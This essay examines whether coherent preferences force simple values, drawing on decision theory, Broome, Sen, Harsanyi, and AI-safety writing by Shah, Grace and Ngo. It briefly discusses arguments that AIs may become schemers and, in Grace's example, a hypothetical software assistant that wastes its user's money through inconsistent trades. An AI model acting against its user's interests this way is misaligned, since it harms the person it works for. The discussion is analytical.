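Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle about probability, shows why that step fails. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle. It has no definite value until someone specifies how to pick the chord.

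The essay *counting arguments in ai safety* applies this to the goals of future AI systems. Its author thinks that hardly any of the possible DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution produced legs without much difficulty. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against a related inference, that AIs are likely to become schemers because schemers can have many different goals. Some readers of the first essay replied that counting still provides some evidence when we know little about how a system gets its goals, and its author agreed. But we do know that nobody gets their values by drawing them at random.

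There is also direct evidence that the things we meet in the world are much more orderly than a random draw. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels in collections of images and tables of data. They usually needed far fewer bits than it takes to list the labels directly, which would almost never be possible if the labels were random. They also found that GPT-3, an early large language model, assigns much higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and that even untrained language models with random settings have a similar bias. If upbringing, evolution or training builds values out of repeated parts, real values may be much more compressible than random ones, but the count can't show how complex human values are.

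The count also doesn't identify any particular ranking as complex. As Goldblum and colleagues note, no one can verify that a given string has no short description. The digits of pi, for example, look patternless, but a short program can print them. If a philosopher looks at the schoolteacher's many commitments and suspects that a short principle lies behind them, nobody can prove him wrong. But he would still need a reason to think so, and the coherence of her preferences doesn't give him one.

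### A consultation and a card game

Truth-telling is a more familiar example than the deck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a bluffing game whose rules allow players to lie. Suppose the teacher plays such a game in the evenings, occasionally sees her doctor, and has the following utilities.

| | She tells the truth | She lies |
|---|---|---|
| Medical consultation | 10 | −20 |
| Bluffing game | 2 | 5 |

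Telling the truth is better than lying by 30 in the consultation but worse by 3 in the game. Truth therefore has no constant weight in her values, and whether it counts for or against an act depends on the situation.

She still can't be money-pumped. She ranks the four outcomes in a single order, with an honest consultation first, then a successful bluff, then an honest game, and a dishonest consultation last. As with the deck, every trade she accepts moves her up this ranking.

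Her values also determine what she should do when she doesn't know which situation she is in. Suppose her doctor is at the card table and asks how much she drinks. He may be worried about her or trying to put her off her game. If p is the chance that he is worried, telling the truth has an expected utility of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, and lying has −20p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 25p. The truth is better whenever p is above 1/11, so she should answer honestly even if she thinks he is probably just playing. This is because lying to a worried doctor is a much worse mistake than being honest in a game.

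It is easy to misdescribe values like these in a way that creates a cycle. The teacher might say that, other things being equal, she doesn't mind whether she is in a consultation or a game. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), a paper on how to represent conditional preferences, shows why this fails if she means it literally. She would be indifferent between lying in a consultation and lying in a game, and between telling the truth in each. But she prefers an honest consultation to a dishonest one, which she would rank equal to a bluff. She also prefers the bluff to an honest game, which she would rank equal to an honest consultation. She would therefore have to prefer an honest consultation to itself. She probably means that she likes an honest consultation as much as a good bluff, and she can consistently give both a 10.

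*Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes moral particularists as holding that nobody can spell out in finite terms when a feature of a situation gives a reason for or against an act. If they are right, the teacher could never finish writing her table. But as long as the endless table gave each outcome one number, her preferences would still contain no cycles for a trader to exploit.

### A short rule that leads in a circle

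A strange short rule can also be coherent. The textbook chapter *Rationality* gives the example of someone who prefers sums of money divisible by seven. This preference fits in one line and is compatible with completeness and transitivity. The academic's rule about prestige and pay was about as short and much more sensible, but it produced a cycle.

Rubinstein's *Decision making and language* (2000) contains another such rule, in which a car buyer compares cars on price, safety, and ranking in a consumer report and prefers whichever is better on most of these criteria. Suppose she scores three cars from 1 to 3 on each criterion, with 3 the best.

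| | Price | Safety | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Car B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Car C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on safety and in the report, C beats B on price and in the report, and A beats C on price and safety. So she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. If she starts with A, a dealer can charge her for three swaps, after which she has A again.

The cycle arises because a different pair of criteria makes up the majority each time, and the rule doesn't take into account how much better one car is than another. If she added up the scores instead, each car would get 6 and she would be indifferent among them. If she counted price double, A would get 9, C would get 8 and B would get 7, and the cycle would disappear.

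People sometimes have preferences that utility theory can't represent. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, drew on experiments to argue that in many economic situations the theory doesn't fit people's preferences even approximately, because it requires transitivity. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, looks back on about sixty years of such experiments and thinks the behaviour makes intuitive sense. The car buyer's rule suggests why, since she could give a good reason for any single choice.

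Rubinstein also proves a result that appears to support the simplicity claim. It concerns rules that use only which of two options is better on each criterion, without mentioning the size of the difference or naming particular options. Such a rule can give a complete and transitive ranking of any set of options only if it puts the criteria in a fixed order of priority and ranks two options by the first criterion on which they differ. For instance, the car buyer could compare prices and look at safety only when the prices were equal.

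So this buyer must follow a simple rule to be coherent, but only because her language is so restricted. Rubinstein starts from the idea that the language in which people state their preferences limits the preferences they can have. If the buyer can also say "a cheap car with poor safety is worse than an expensive one with good safety, unless the report is excellent", she can have many more coherent rankings, and most of them take longer to state.

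### Values that depend on the situation

Some writers on AI see context-dependent values as evidence against using utility functions at all. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the pseudonymous DragonGod doubts that humans, animals or advanced AI systems are well described as maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function. DragonGod draws on shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how learning systems acquire values. In shard theory, a value is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened, and it is more active in some situations than in others. The objection is that no fixed function can combine values whose weights change with the situation.

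Whether this is right depends on what makes the weights change. Suppose first that they change with something the agent includes in its description of the outcome. Write c for the context and x for everything else, and let each value v have a weight w that depends on the context:

U(c, x) = w₁(c)v₁(x) + w₂(c)v₂(x) + …

The weights can vary by any amount while U remains one fixed function of the whole outcome. In the teacher's table, for example, her weight on truth changes from 30 in the surgery to −3 in a card game, but the table stays the same.

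Now suppose the weights depend on something outside the outcome. Turner, in a remark DragonGod quotes, uses dogs and diamonds as examples of things an agent might value. An agent could want dogs more when it is looking at a dog and diamonds more when looking at a diamond, without caring what it was looking at when it traded. It starts with a diamond. A trader shows it a dog, and it gives him the diamond and a dollar for the dog. He then hides the dog, shows it the diamond, and swaps them back for another dollar. The agent has lost two dollars, and nothing else it cares about has changed. A fixed utility function would have to rank the dog above the diamond during the first trade and below it during the second, so no such function exists, and the objection is correct here.

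The same thing happens to anyone whose choices depend on the wording of a question or the order of a menu when they don't care about either. An agent that foresaw the whole series might refuse the first trade, but it would still have no single ranking of dogs and diamonds. It could also treat a diamond chosen while looking at a dog as a different outcome from one chosen while looking at a diamond. Whether this is reasonable depends on how finely an agent may divide outcomes.

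DragonGod also points out that people's preferences change over time. But a utility function represents an agent's preferences at a particular time, so someone who hated opera at thirty and loves it at fifty may have been coherent at both ages.

Much of the disagreement in the comments on DragonGod's post seems to be about simplicity. One commenter argued that large AI models trained to predict text probably don't have strong coherence if it requires a simple, narrowly focused utility function, but may already have a good deal of it if it requires only that what a model does in one context doesn't undermine what it does in another. DragonGod asked several people whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximizer, and in one place specified that the utility function would be simple and unitary. Most of us would refuse that pill, since a simple function would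 probably leave out things we care about. A pill that kept all our context-dependent values and stopped us from paying to swap the same two things back and forth would be much more attractive.

Another commenter expected that a sufficiently intelligent agent made of such values would notice that they were a mess of context-dependent influences and refine them into something more like a utility function, to get more of what it wants. DragonGod replied that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. The commenter has a point about agents like the one with the dog and the diamond, which waste money. But such an agent could stop the waste by deciding what it prefers in each situation it cares about. It would then have a utility function, which could be as messy as its old values.

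### Coherence by added exceptions

The teacher could proceed in the same way and settle her conflicts one at a time. This can go wrong. Suppose a friend with a patchy record asks her for a reference. She could write an honest letter, write a flattering one, or decline. Over the years she has settled three conflicts like this:

- She would rather write an honest letter than a flattering one, because employers rely on her.
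- She would rather write a flattering letter than decline, because declining would let a friend down.
- She would rather decline than write an honest letter, because the letter would do the friend more harm.

Each decision was reasonable when she had only those two options. Together they form a cycle.

To make her preferences coherent, she has to reverse at least one of the three pairwise preferences. She might decide, for example, that an honest letter is better than declining. Adding a rule to write the honest letter when all three options are available would not be enough, because it would leave the pairwise preferences unchanged. Somebody who offered her the options two at a time could still lead her from one to the next and back to where she started.

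A simple way to test whether a set of preferences contains a cycle is to draw a point for each outcome and, for each preference, including the exceptions, an arrow from the worse outcome to the better one. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) states, for conditional preferences, that a ranking satisfies all of them if and only if it is a topological sort of this graph, a list of the outcomes that agrees with every arrow. Such a list exists unless some path of arrows leads back to where it started.

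So before the teacher adds the exception "X is better than Y", she should check whether her existing arrows already lead from X to Y. If they do, her other preferences imply that Y is better than X, and the exception would create a cycle. Otherwise, she can safely add it. For any pair she hasn't settled, at least one direction must be safe. If both would create a cycle, her arrows would already lead from X to Y and back, so her preferences would have contained a cycle before she added anything.

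So an agent with finitely many outcomes and no cycles in its preferences can always complete its ranking one comparison at a time, without having to find a principle that explains the comparisons. It can then assign numbers to the outcomes, as the card agent did.

In practice, people add exceptions that cover many cases at once, such as "you may lie in games". Boutilier and colleagues prove that these cause no cycles as long as the features can be put in an order in which the agent's preference about each one depends only on earlier ones. Their example is a diner who prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and wants white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. The proof builds a ranking by starting with a feature that depends on no others, here the soup, and putting every dinner with the better soup above every dinner with the worse one. It then ranks the dinners within each group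 by the next feature, using the preferences that apply to that group. The diner's ranking is fish soup with white wine, fish soup with red, vegetable soup with red, and vegetable soup with white.

Exceptions to exceptions often fit this pattern. For example, killing is wrong, except in self-defence, except when the defence is an overreaction. Each clause depends on facts mentioned in the earlier ones, and the list can grow indefinitely without creating a cycle.

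Consistent preferences can still be very complicated. Suppose an agent considers ten yes/no features in order, and its preference about each one depends on all the earlier ones. Listing its preferences takes one entry for each combination of earlier features, which means one entry for the first feature, two for the second, four for the third, and 512 for the tenth, for a total of 1,023. Each entry can be filled in either way, so there are 2¹⁰²³ different sets of preferences, and every one of them is consistent with some ranking. Most of them have no description much shorter than the list of entries.

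Preferences can form a cycle when each of two choices depends on the other. Suppose someone wants her scarf to match whatever coat she is wearing, but wants her coat to contrast with whatever scarf she is wearing. Both come in red and black. With the red coat, she prefers the red scarf to the black one. With the black scarf, she prefers the red coat to the black one. With the black coat, she prefers the black scarf to the red one. With the red scarf, she prefers the black coat to the red one, which brings her back to the all-red outfit she began with.

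Her preferences about the coat and the scarf can depend on each other without producing a cycle. If she wanted each to match the other, she would prefer the two matching outfits to the other two. When the dependence does produce a cycle, Boutilier and colleagues suggest a remedy that works for the coat and scarf, which is to treat them as a single feature, the outfit, and rank the four outfits directly. She has to give up at least one of her four preferences to do this, but she doesn't need a general principle about clothes.

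## How finely an agent may describe its options

The woman with the coats and scarves can also remove the cycle without giving up any of her four preferences. She can deny that the all-red outfit is a single outcome, and treat wearing all red when she could have changed her scarf as different from wearing all red when she could have changed her coat. She then likes the first best and the second least, with the other three outfits in between.

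A similar move can be quite reasonable, even though this one looks like a trick. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. (He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured.) He therefore prefers home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home.

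If Maurice splits "home" into "home" and "home after refusing the mountains", he can rank his options from best to worst as home, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing the mountains. A trader can still lead him through the same cycle of trades. Once the trader has offered him the mountains, staying at home means refusing them, so Maurice pays a dollar to go. He pays another to switch to Rome and a third to go home. He is back where he started and three dollars poorer, but he can say that he got something for his money, because he can now stay at home without being a coward, which he couldn't do after the first offer.

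Herb, an investor in another of Filipović's examples, has a weaker justification for his cyclic preferences. His only objective is a high return, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. He too can split an outcome in two, ranking Fiat-instead-of-Renault first, then Renault, then Volkswagen, then Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. The same method works for any three options in a cycle. If agents may split outcomes however they like, no preferences count as cyclic and transitivity rules nothing out.

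### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, considered the finest possible description, in which an outcome is the entire history of the world, including everything the agent does. Any agent then maximizes a utility function that equals 1 if every action the agent takes in that history is the one it would in fact take in that situation, and 0 otherwise.

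The academic who traded professorships with the dean could accept or refuse each of his three offers, which makes eight possible histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the history in which she accepts all three and 0 to the other seven. That function ranks paying three dollars to end up with the post she started with above every alternative. If she had refused the second offer instead, another function could have ranked that history highest.

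Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's point with a creature called Alex that just twitches on the ground. Alex may want exactly this series of twitches, and wanting that isn't irrational. Similarly, someone who pays an airline to take her to Paris and then pays it to bring her back hasn't been money-pumped, because she wanted to be in Paris for a while and then come home.

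Shah was arguing against the idea that coherence alone makes a highly intelligent machine goal-directed, and so perhaps dangerous. Alex presumably isn't goal-directed in any sense of the term. Shah's construction also matters for simplicity, because a utility function built this way is about as long as the shortest description of the behaviour it copies. The function is short if Alex twitches once a second and will almost certainly take about a million bits if Alex twitches according to a million coin tosses, but it satisfies the axioms equally well in both cases.

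The axioms still constrain the preferences of an agent that cares about whole histories, but they don't constrain its behaviour. The agent would be incoherent if it preferred one history to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. However, it lives through only one history, so its behaviour would never reveal the cycle.

A narrower definition of an outcome might restore the constraint. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) compares two definitions. An outcome can be a world-trajectory, which is the whole course of the universe from beginning to end, or a world-state, which is a snapshot of the universe at one instant. An agent that cares about states assigns each one a fixed value. The worth of being in a state is that value plus the expected worth of the best course of action from there.

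Suppose someone pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, and she could have stayed in any of the three cities, she seems to have spent $150 to end up where she started. But she may simply prefer the round trip to staying, if outcomes are trajectories.

Preferences defined only over states of the world at a single moment rule out some sensible aims. You might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot contains enough information to tell whether you succeeded, since the records for earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through, and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest. Most people also care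 to some extent about keeping promises or acting honourably, which depends on what happened earlier. One could object that the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete snapshot does contain the past. Ngo replies that in this case preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

States are also too finely described to show that the traveller is inconsistent. When she gets back to San Francisco she is a few hours older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip, so she isn't in the state she left. We normally ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice-cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think her preferences are inconsistent, although accepting the second offer would leave her with an ice-cream and the memory of having refused one. But none of the axioms requires an agent to ignore these differences.

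Ngo concludes that coherence is a useful prediction about clever agents only if we sort outcomes by the features that people consider important. He would rather give up formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. (He later added that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad thrust.)

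### Cake, cowardice and outside information

Economists had a related problem when they tried to test choices for consistency without considering people's aims. According to one standard test, if you choose an option from a menu, you should still choose it when other options disappear. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake fails this test, though her choices consistently follow a reasonable rule. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If the large slice is gone, she takes the small one, even though the medium one is still there.

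Amartya Sen, who used examples of this kind, argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that purely internal consistency is a confused idea, because we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. If the guest wants as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice, both her choices were right. If she just wants as much cake as possible, both were wrong. If she is trying to eat as little as she can, only the first was wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove that choices are right, either. A guest who always takes the largest slice will pass, but if she was trying to be polite, she chose wrongly every time.

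Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008) responds to Sen by building norms into the definition of rational choice. In the cake example, we could first strike out the largest slice on each menu, as politeness requires, and then look for a ranking that explains the choices among the remaining slices. Placing medium above small is enough. A formal test is still possible, but someone must first supply the norm, which may be a single rule about cake or a whole code of etiquette.

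Broome wants the outside information to come from what is good. He says we should treat two outcomes as distinct when, and only when, they differ in a way that would justify preferring one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. Another form of his rule lets an agent split outcomes freely but requires indifference between them unless they differ in a justifier. Cowardice makes a week at home worse, so Maurice may split "home". The name of the company Herb turned down doesn't affect the return on his Fiat shares, so presumably Herb may not split "Fiat".

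This rule is a problem for a popular view of rationality. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, describes moderate followers of David Hume, who think that no preference is irrational on its own, although some preferences can't rationally be held together. Decision theorists who rely only on the axioms generally hold a similar view. But under Broome's rule, some single preferences are irrational, such as a preference between two weeks at home that differ in nothing that matters. Broome thinks moderates must either accept this or admit that rationality places no limits on practical choices.

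The rule is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing real ones. Filipović doubts that we can say whether this feeling is a justifier. If it is, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen seems to be one too. If it isn't, Maurice may reasonably wonder why he should ignore something he minds.

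James Dreier proposed a test that relies only on the agent's own preferences. If Maurice's new ranking is genuine, he must prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can only imagine this choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever the mountains are the alternative. If he would still rather be in the mountains, his ranking contains a cycle after all. Filipović objects that Herb can pass the test too, if we simply suppose that he has the matching imaginary preferences. That seems right, so the test can identify people who misdescribe their preferences but not people whose preferences are merely odd.

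### Grace's reply about the twitching agent

Grace accepts that any behaviour could come from a coherent agent, but she denies that this makes coherence irrelevant to what agents will do, because some behaviours may still be much more likely than others. She also points out that inventing a utility function for Alex doesn't show that Alex has it. If Alex actually has several conflicting urges and can notice and correct them, Alex has a reason to change, even if we could invent a utility function that fits the twitching.

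In her more realistic example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then to a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes morning classes he can't attend. Perhaps the assistant likes agreeing to things, or likes prices with a larger sum of prime factors. But if it wants its user to have a gym, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

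Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars look the same from the outside, but we'd expect the second to drive off once the argument is over.

She thinks such pressure will usually produce small repairs. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of twelve. It is much less likely to come to value one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, so it will push the world harder in whatever direction it already was. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that Shah's argument is technically sound but similarly argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

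It is unclear how strong this pressure is. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a short summary also by Grace, an agent can respond to the pressure only if it can detect its incoherence and change its own preferences. The likely losses must also be large enough to matter and must motivate the agent to become coherent. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently in Allais's puzzle. Shah accepts that an agent that already cares about things may come under this pressure, but he disputes the earlier step from being intelligent to caring about anything.

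Grace concedes in brackets that an agent valuing a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays, and at ten on every other day, faces no obvious pressure from within to change, because it isn't incoherent. This is the most important part of her essay for the simplicity claim. Part of what she means by "goal-directed" is behaving similarly across situations. The agent falls short of that, but her argument gives it no reason to become more goal-directed.

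An agent's trades alone don't show whether it has been foolish, because that depends on what it cares about. Suppose a trader sells an agent a red ball for fourteen blue ones on Tuesday and buys it back for eleven on Wednesday, leaving the agent three blue balls down. If the agent cares only about which balls it ends up with, it has been foolish. If it cares about having a red ball on a Tuesday, it has given up three blue balls for that, much as people pay to hire a suit for a wedding.

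Pressure to simplify an agent's values could also come from its maker. As Grace remarks, if you would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. You would then have a reason to remove its special attitude to Tuesdays, because you don't share it. If you did share it and the AI ignored Tuesdays, you would have a reason to make its values more complicated.

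### Three limits on splitting

Coherence can rule out behaviour only if there is some limit on how finely an agent may distinguish outcomes. If that limit itself required simple values, then a coherent agent would need simple values after all, because the requirement would be built into the definition of an outcome.

Any limit on how finely an agent may describe its options lowers the maximum length of a description of its values. Each of the 1,024 cards in the deck had ten yes/no features, and a typical ranking took about 8,769 bits to describe. If three of those features make no difference, cards that differ only in those three count as the same outcome. That leaves 128 outcomes, and a typical ranking of them takes about 716 bits. But the limit doesn't require the ranking of those 128 outcomes to have any pattern.

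Broome's rule lets an agent distinguish options only by differences that justify a preference. The schoolteacher can keep most of her context-dependent values under this rule, because lying to a worried doctor clearly differs from bluffing at cards in a way that matters. She might have to give up a few quirks, such as minding lies more on Tuesdays. The rule doesn't limit how many differences can justify a preference or how they combine, so someone who agrees with Ross that there are many basic duties can satisfy it with a very long and irregular utility function.

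Broome's rule requires simplicity when combined with certain ethical views. A utilitarian thinks that only differences in welfare justify a preference, so outcomes with equal welfare must rank equally. Kagan's objection to dangling distinctions would have a milder effect, since a difference would count only if some more general distinction explained it. In both cases the simplicity comes from the ethical view, which one can reject while keeping the rule.

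If outcomes are physical end states, their descriptions can include much less context. The teacher can care about keeping a promise only through the traces it leaves, such as her friend's memory of it, and a false memory would count just the same. Her values can still be irregular, since she could rank 1,024 final arrangements of the furniture in her classroom by shuffling photographs of them. Coherence also still rules out little, because the sunburnt traveller can say that she preferred the state she ended in. To find her incoherent, we would have to treat states with only trivial differences as the same, and physics doesn't determine which differences are trivial.

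A third option is to let an agent distinguish outcomes only by features that it represents and cares about. This still allows all of the teacher's context-dependent values. Alex now has an excuse only if something inside it represents the right twitch for each history. The agent that paid to swap a dog for a diamond and back again no longer has one, since it didn't care what it had been looking at when it traded.

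An agent's memory limits how long a description of its values can be. If a history contains 300 yes/no events, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible histories, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No agent can store a separate, arbitrary number for each of them, so real values must have some regularity. But they can still be too complex to reduce to a few principles. A typical ranking of outcomes with twenty yes/no features takes about 2.4 megabytes to store, roughly the size of a photograph.

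Filipović thinks limits of this kind are too permissive, because the agent's interests decide both what counts as an outcome and how it ranks. Herb minds buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, so the limits would let him treat that as a different outcome from buying Fiat when Volkswagen is unavailable. But the description of Herb allows two readings. If returns are his only objective, his feelings are not part of what he wants, and his preferences are cyclic. If he also wants to avoid an unpleasant feeling, returns are not his only objective, and he is a peculiar but coherent investor. We can tell these cases apart only if we can learn what he cares about by some means other than watching him trade.

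Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity in some domains but not in others. Maurice would then be perfectly rational even though his preferences are intransitive. On this view, a reflective agent wouldn't always need to be coherent, which is a problem for the argument from coherence to systematized values even before the question of simplicity arises.

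All three limits require that some differences between options not matter to the agent, but none of them alone requires the differences that do matter to follow from a few general principles.

Simplicity has a more modest role in helping an observer guess which outcomes an agent distinguishes. If we watch the academic pay the dean three times, we will probably conclude that she is confused, because the alternative is that she has a special desire for exactly those three trades. Shah allows that coherence arguments work well enough for an agent that cares about things, if we assume that those things are likely to be simple. This is a reasonable way to interpret strangers, but it assumes that simple values are more common, and we could find that assumption wrong by asking the academic or looking inside the machine.

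### Whether a utility function has to be compact

Some people would object that a utility function is worth talking about only if it gives a simple account of what an agent wants. Otherwise, they say, it would be better to speak of a set of preferences, or perhaps a toolkit.

Shah's construction shows what is right about this. We can write down his utility function for Alex only if we already know everything Alex would do, so although Alex does maximize it, we learn nothing new by saying so.

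But a utility function can be useful without being simple. With 1,024 outcomes there are 523,776 pairs to compare, and a utility function replaces them with 1,024 numbers. The same numbers also determine every choice between lotteries, of which there are infinitely many. The teacher's table of four numbers followed no principle, but she could use it to decide how to answer her doctor over cards, and again on any later evening. A utility function is informative because it is shorter than the list of choices it accounts for, and it can be much shorter than that list while still being far too long to state as a few principles.

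One can reserve the term "utility function" for compact cases, but then von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem no longer guarantees that a coherent agent has one. The agent that ranks outcomes by a shuffled deck wouldn't have one, even though a trader still couldn't exploit its preferences to take its money.

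## The extra premises that turn coherence into a simple theory

Some well-known arguments start from coherent preferences, or from one of the axioms, and end with a theory that fits in a sentence, such as "the more well-being in total, the better". But each also uses a premise that isn't among the four axioms, and the simplicity comes from that premise. The extra premise is usually a form of separability, the assumption that we can score the parts of an outcome independently and add up the scores.

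### Adding across tickets and adding across features

The independence axiom does not imply separability. Expected utility is a sum over whole possible worlds, only one of which comes about, and not over the parts of a single world.

Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, trace the axiom's history and show how much its early defenders relied on the fact that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that, because of this, the alternatives can't complement each other. A left shoe is worth more to you if you have the right one, but if a coin toss gets you a left shoe on heads and a right shoe on tails, the toss can't give you both. The economist Paul Samuelson doubted the axiom until 1950, when thinking at length about the words "mutually exclusive" persuaded him to accept it.

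Fishburn and Wakker use the name "conjoint independence" for the condition that features two options share should make no difference to the choice between them. Mathematically, it is the same as a condition that Leonard Savage proposed for uncertain events, with features in place of events. However, Samuelson's reason for accepting the condition does not apply to features, because the features of a single outcome occur together, as the two shoes in a pair can.

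Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, distinguish two sets of conditions. The first set, which they call coherence conditions, allows a utility function to represent someone's preferences. The second allows that function to be split into a score for each feature. Analysts want to split it mainly because people struggle to compare options that differ in many ways at once.

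Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) gives an exact test for whether a utility function is a sum of separate scores, one for each feature. The agent must be indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same chances for each feature taken singly. If utility is such a sum, its expected value is the sum of the expected scores, so it can't matter which features occur together.

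The schoolteacher from the earlier example gave an honest consultation a utility of 10, a dishonest one −20, an honest game 2 and a bluff 5. We can offer her two lotteries:

- An even chance of an honest consultation or a bluff averages (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5.
- An even chance of a dishonest consultation or an honest game averages (−20 + 2)/2 = −9.

In both lotteries she has an even chance of a consultation or a game, and an even chance of telling the truth or lying. An additive agent would be indifferent between them, but she prefers the first lottery by 16.5. Since her preferences satisfy all four axioms, she is coherent but not additive.

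Sometimes only an agent's choices between gambles show that her values don't add. The teacher valued a week with f hours with friends and w hours of enjoyable work at f × w. As long as she chooses between definite weeks with some of each, we could use log f + log w instead, which ranks those weeks in the same order, and her values would look additive. But by her own measure, an even chance of (2, 2) or (8, 8) averages 34, while an even chance of (2, 8) or (8, 2) averages 16. Both gambles give her an even chance of 2 or 8 hours of each kind, so an additive measure would value them equally.

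Abdellaoui and Gonzales describe a weaker condition that her preferences over weeks do satisfy. It requires only that her preferences between gambles on one feature stay the same whatever level the other is fixed at. This allows one extra term, in which the two scores are multiplied together. Her preferences about truth fail even this condition, because she prefers truth in a consultation and lies in a game.

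Separability would greatly simplify an agent's values. With ten yes/no features, a utility function may need 1,024 numbers, but an additive one needs only a starting value and ten weights. With thirty features, an additive function needs thirty-one numbers instead of about a billion. The thirty weights may still follow no pattern, so even an agent with additive utility could have thirty unrelated principles.

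### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the best-known result that leads from coherence towards utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, considers a group of people and an observer who ranks outcomes for the group as a whole. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Each person has coherent preferences.
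- The observer has coherent preferences.
- If everyone in the group is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer.

The last is a Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Such conditions require a ranking for the group to respect whatever its members agree on. From these assumptions it follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, apart from a constant that we can set to zero:

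W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

We can rule out negative weights by strengthening the Pareto condition so that the observer never opposes a change that some people want and nobody minds.

Two people are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose Rosa and Karl may each get a prize worth 1 to them or nothing, worth 0. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get prizes or neither does. In another, it decides which of them gets the only prize. Rosa has an even chance of a prize either way, and so does Karl, so both are indifferent. The Pareto condition then requires the observer to be indifferent too, which means that

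W(1, 1) + W(0, 0) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1).

This is the same additivity test, with people in place of features. The observer's values are additive because of the Pareto condition, since coherence alone would not have made them additive.

For example, an observer who dislikes inequality might assign a utility of 3 if both get prizes, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The shared coin toss averages 1.5 and the other averages 1, so she prefers the shared one. She is coherent, but she violates the Pareto condition.

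There is a good argument against her. If the other lottery were made very slightly better for both Rosa and Karl, they would both prefer it, but she would presumably still choose the shared toss for them, which neither wants. She could answer that she cares about how people end up relative to each other, and that the other lottery is certain to leave one of them worse off than the other. She can take either side of this disagreement about fairness without being incoherent.

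The theorem makes the rule for combining people's utilities simple. Suppose Rosa cares only about ten yes/no features of her own life, and Karl only about ten features of his. Together they have 1,048,576 possible outcomes, but the observer needs only 1,024 utilities for each person and two weights. The utilities themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. If Rosa ranked her outcomes at random and Karl didn't care about anything, the observer would have to adopt Rosa's random ranking.

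Reaching utilitarianism takes more premises, because Harsanyi's theorem allows some people's utilities to have more weight than others'. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online essay, points out that one could add an assumption that everyone is equal, but that Harsanyi didn't think this was necessary. He imagined someone choosing between situations with an equal chance of being in anyone's place, and argued that a rational person would then maximize the average of everyone's utilities. But giving everyone an equal chance is already a way of counting everyone equally. Each person's utility scale also has an arbitrary unit, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone specifies how different people's units compare.

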